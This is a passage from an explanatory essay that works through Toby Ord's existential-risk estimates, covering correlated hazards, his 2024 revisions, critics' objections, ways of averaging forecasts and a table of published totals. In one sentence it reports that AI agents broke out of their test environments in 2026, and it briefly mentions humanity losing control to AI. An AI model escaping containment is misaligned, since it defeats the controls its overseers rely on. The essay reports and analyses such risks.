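The formula gives 17.8 percent, close to Ord's rounded total of 1 in 6, or 16.7 percent. Adding the rows gives 19.0 percent. Addition would be correct if each row were the chance that its cause is the one that ends humanity's prospects, since that can happen only once.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his 1 in 6 estimate allows for people recognising the danger and acting on it. If the world kept mostly ignoring these risks, his figure would be about 1 in 3. He also dates a catastrophe from when it becomes unavoidable, so climate change could count this century even if the collapse came later. Rowe and Beard (2018) note in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* that any alarming estimate may lead people to take precautions, which makes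 the estimate too high.

### Hazards with a common cause

The formula assumes independence, but a hostile century would make several of these hazards worse together. Suppose two hazards each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If they are independent, the total is 19 percent. Now suppose that both depend on relations between the great powers, which have an even chance of being bad. In a bad century each hazard has a 19 percent chance, and in a good one each has a 1 percent chance. The average for each is still 10 percent, but the total is

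0.5 × (1 − 0.81²) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 18.2 percent

The total falls because the disasters cluster in the bad centuries, and a century with two catastrophes counts only once. In the earlier example of four safeguards, a shared cause raised the danger because the disaster required all of them to fail. However strongly the risks in Ord's table depend on each other, the total must lie between the largest, 10 percent, and their sum, 19 percent.

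Forgetting the shared cause when estimating each hazard is a more serious mistake. Someone who assumes a peaceful century when estimating the risk from engineered pandemics will give too low a figure. Ord thinks that war between great powers adds more than a percentage point of existential risk over the century, much more than all the natural hazards together. Such a war has no row of its own because it would do its damage largely through the other hazards, for example by leading governments to use nuclear weapons or develop pathogens, so a separate row would count the same catastrophes twice.

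The formula can also leave out combinations of hazards. A pandemic and a nuclear war might each leave enough survivors to rebuild, but a nuclear war during a pandemic might not. If the estimator considered each hazard only on its own, no row covers this case, and the true total could be higher than the sum.

### An allowance for the unforeseen

Without the row for unforeseen human-made risks, Ord's total would be 15.0 percent, so the row adds a little under 3 percentage points. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he didn't make the estimate smaller because today's risks would have been hard to foresee in the past, but he was less able to say why it shouldn't be larger. Koehler suggested that a century is a short time for new dangers to appear, and Ord agreed that this could be right. He also thought there was a decent chance that humanity would start managing such risks better, which would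 reduce the danger even from causes nobody can name yet.

The allowance for unforeseen risks makes up about a sixth of his total, so he assumes that people have already identified the sources of most of this century's risk. If the unforeseen risks were as large as all the others together, the total would be about 28 percent. The allowance for unforeseen natural risks can be much smaller because humanity has survived for so long.

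### Ord's revisions and his critics

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord reviewed four of the largest risks but declined to give new numbers. He said he had rounded most of his original estimates to the nearest factor of 10, and none had moved that far. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were following a lower path than the worst scenarios and scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. In the comments, a reader pointed out that scientists now also expect serious harm at lower temperatures, and a reply, apparently from Ord, conceded that "mixed" might be a better summary.

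He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in early 2026, and a foundation that had supplied about 45 percent of the funding for arms reduction work had withdrawn. He saw large changes in both directions for pandemics and AI. One of his reassuring points about AI was that language models aren't inherently agents, though he expected people to make agents out of them. Companies have since done so, and some of those agents broke out of their test environments in 2026.

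The revisions on climate and nuclear war barely affect his total. Tripling both figures would add about 0.3 percentage points, while raising the AI estimate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5 would add 9. Critics have therefore concentrated on his largest estimates.

One objection to the 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics is that extinction would be extraordinarily difficult. If 7,000 survivors could rebuild the species, a pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent of humanity. If everyone caught a disease as deadly as the worst strain of Ebola, which kills about 90 percent of its victims, 800 million people would survive. Ord answers that natural diseases evolve to spread, while a person could design one to kill, and that his definition of existential catastrophe also includes a collapse from which the survivors never recover. But the designer would need the skill to make and test the pathogen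 without anyone noticing, and vaccines and quarantine would have to fail almost everywhere.

Ord gets his 1 in 10 for AI by multiplying a 50 percent chance that someone builds AI more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20 percent chance that humanity then loses control of its future. He isn't claiming that the AI would kill everyone. It's unclear whether the row also covers people losing control gradually, or someone using an obedient system to seize power. A reader who counts these separately might think his figure is too low.

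He calls the estimates rough and says each could easily be 3 times too high or too low. The total would be 47 percent if all of them were too low by that factor and 6 percent if all were too high. Even this range may be too narrow for hazards with no historical record.

The most extreme criticism in the comments came from a reader called Vasco, who used his own models to estimate that nuclear war has about a 6 in a trillion chance of causing extinction each year. He calculated that Ord's figure was more than 800,000 times as high. Another reader replied that nobody could be so sure of a model, the same objection *Probing the Improbable* makes to the collider studies. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that Vasco's reasoning was badly wrong, and the annual risk in that case were 1 in a million, the corrected figure would be about 1 in a billion, or 170 times his estimate.

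Vasco answered that he had allowed for some uncertainty, and that a model which contradicts the historical record deserves less weight in the first place. He said past human heights are enough to show that nobody born in 2024 will grow taller than the distance from the Earth to the Sun. His critic made the good point that people have several separate reasons to be certain about height. Muscles couldn't support such a body, it would run out of food and air, and nobody lives long enough to grow that much. But Vasco's model of nuclear war assumes that a world unable to produce enough food would have only a 1 in a million chance of extinction, and no similar physical limits support that figure.

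### Averaging estimates that are far apart

An estimator who can't decide between two such figures may want to average them, but different kinds of average give very different answers. Suppose one expert says 0.01 percent and another says 10 percent. The arithmetic mean is about 5 percent. The alternative is to convert each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiply the two odds and take the square root:

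√(0.0001 × 0.111) ≈ 0.0033

This is the geometric mean of the odds, and it corresponds to a probability of about 0.3 percent, a fifteenth of the arithmetic mean.

As with a larger panel, the arithmetic mean suits an estimator who thinks the experts are equally likely to be right. With two experts, it is the same calculation as the correction for argument error, with P(A) equal to one half. The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts are looking at the same evidence and each misjudges it by some factor that is as likely to be too high as too low. It also handles new evidence consistently. If both experts learn something that multiplies their odds by 10, the geometric mean of their odds also rises by a factor of 10, but the arithmetic mean of their probabilities does not.

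Each kind of average has a weakness. With two experts, the arithmetic mean cannot fall below half of the higher estimate, even if the other expert has excellent reasons for saying 1 in a billion. One overconfident person's estimate can drag the geometric mean down, and a single estimate of zero makes it zero. Forecasters do give such answers. According to the comments on *The Precipice Revisited*, 10 of 161 participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at exactly zero.

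People face the same choice when they reduce a range to a single figure. Rowe and Beard cite a study that puts the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.001 to 7 percent a year, with 90 percent confidence. The midpoint is 3.5 percent a year, which implies a 93 percent chance of war between 2027 and 2100. The geometric mean of the odds at the two ends is about 0.09 percent a year, which implies a 6 percent chance. Neither is the study's best estimate, which depends on how likely the values inside the range are. Rowe and Beard warn that policymakers often reduce ranges to single figures, or ignore a danger because the range is wide, even though an upper limit of 7 percent a year is a reason to pay more attention.

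### The published totals compared

The table lists the main published estimates of total risk. The last column converts each estimate to the period from 2027 to 2100, assuming a constant annual rate and no catastrophe since the estimate was made.

| Source and date | Method | Outcome | Period | Estimate | 2027–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Personal judgment | Existential catastrophe | None stated | At least 25% | Not convertible |
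| Rees, 2003 | Personal judgment | Civilisational setback | To 2100 | 50% | 41% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Survey of participants | Extinction | To 2100 | 19% | 16% |
| Simpson, 2016 | Doomsday argument | In effect, extinction | Per year | 0.2% | 14% |
| Ord, 2020 | Personal judgment, hazard by hazard | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 1 in 6 | 13% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Median after debate | Extinction | To 2100 | 6% | 6% |
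| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Median after debate | Extinction | To 2100 | 1% | 1% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Median after debate | A tenth of humanity dies within five years | To 2100 | 20% | 19% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Median after debate | A tenth of humanity dies within five years | To 2100 | 9% | 9% |

The same people in the tournament estimated both outcomes, so their answers show how much of the spread comes from the choice of outcome. Superforecasters gave 1 percent for extinction and 9 percent for the milder catastrophe, while experts gave 6 and 20 percent. Changing the outcome multiplies the estimate by 9 for superforecasters and 3.3 for experts, and changing the group multiplies it by 6 for extinction and 2.2 for catastrophe. On a logarithmic scale, the choice of outcome accounts for a little over half of the twentyfold difference between the lowest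 and highest figures, and disagreement between the groups accounts for the rest.

AI is the largest part of that disagreement. The experts' figure for extinction is 5 percentage points higher than the superforecasters', and their figures for AI alone differ by 2.6 points. Ord's total is nearly 16 points higher than the superforecasters' figure for extinction, and AI accounts for almost 10 of those points. Some of AI's share arises because Ord also counts a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive.

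But even if everyone agreed about AI, they would still disagree about the total. Subtracting the AI risk, which is only approximate for medians, leaves the experts' figure for extinction at about 3 percent and the superforecasters' at about 0.6 percent, a fivefold difference. Ord's total without AI is about 9 percent. Nearly all of that comes from engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and other human-made dangers, which, like AI, have no long record. Supervolcanoes, asteroids, stellar explosions and naturally arising pandemics have the best records, and together they add about 0.02 percentage points. Even if Ord had underestimated them tenfold, his total would rise by less than 0.2 points.
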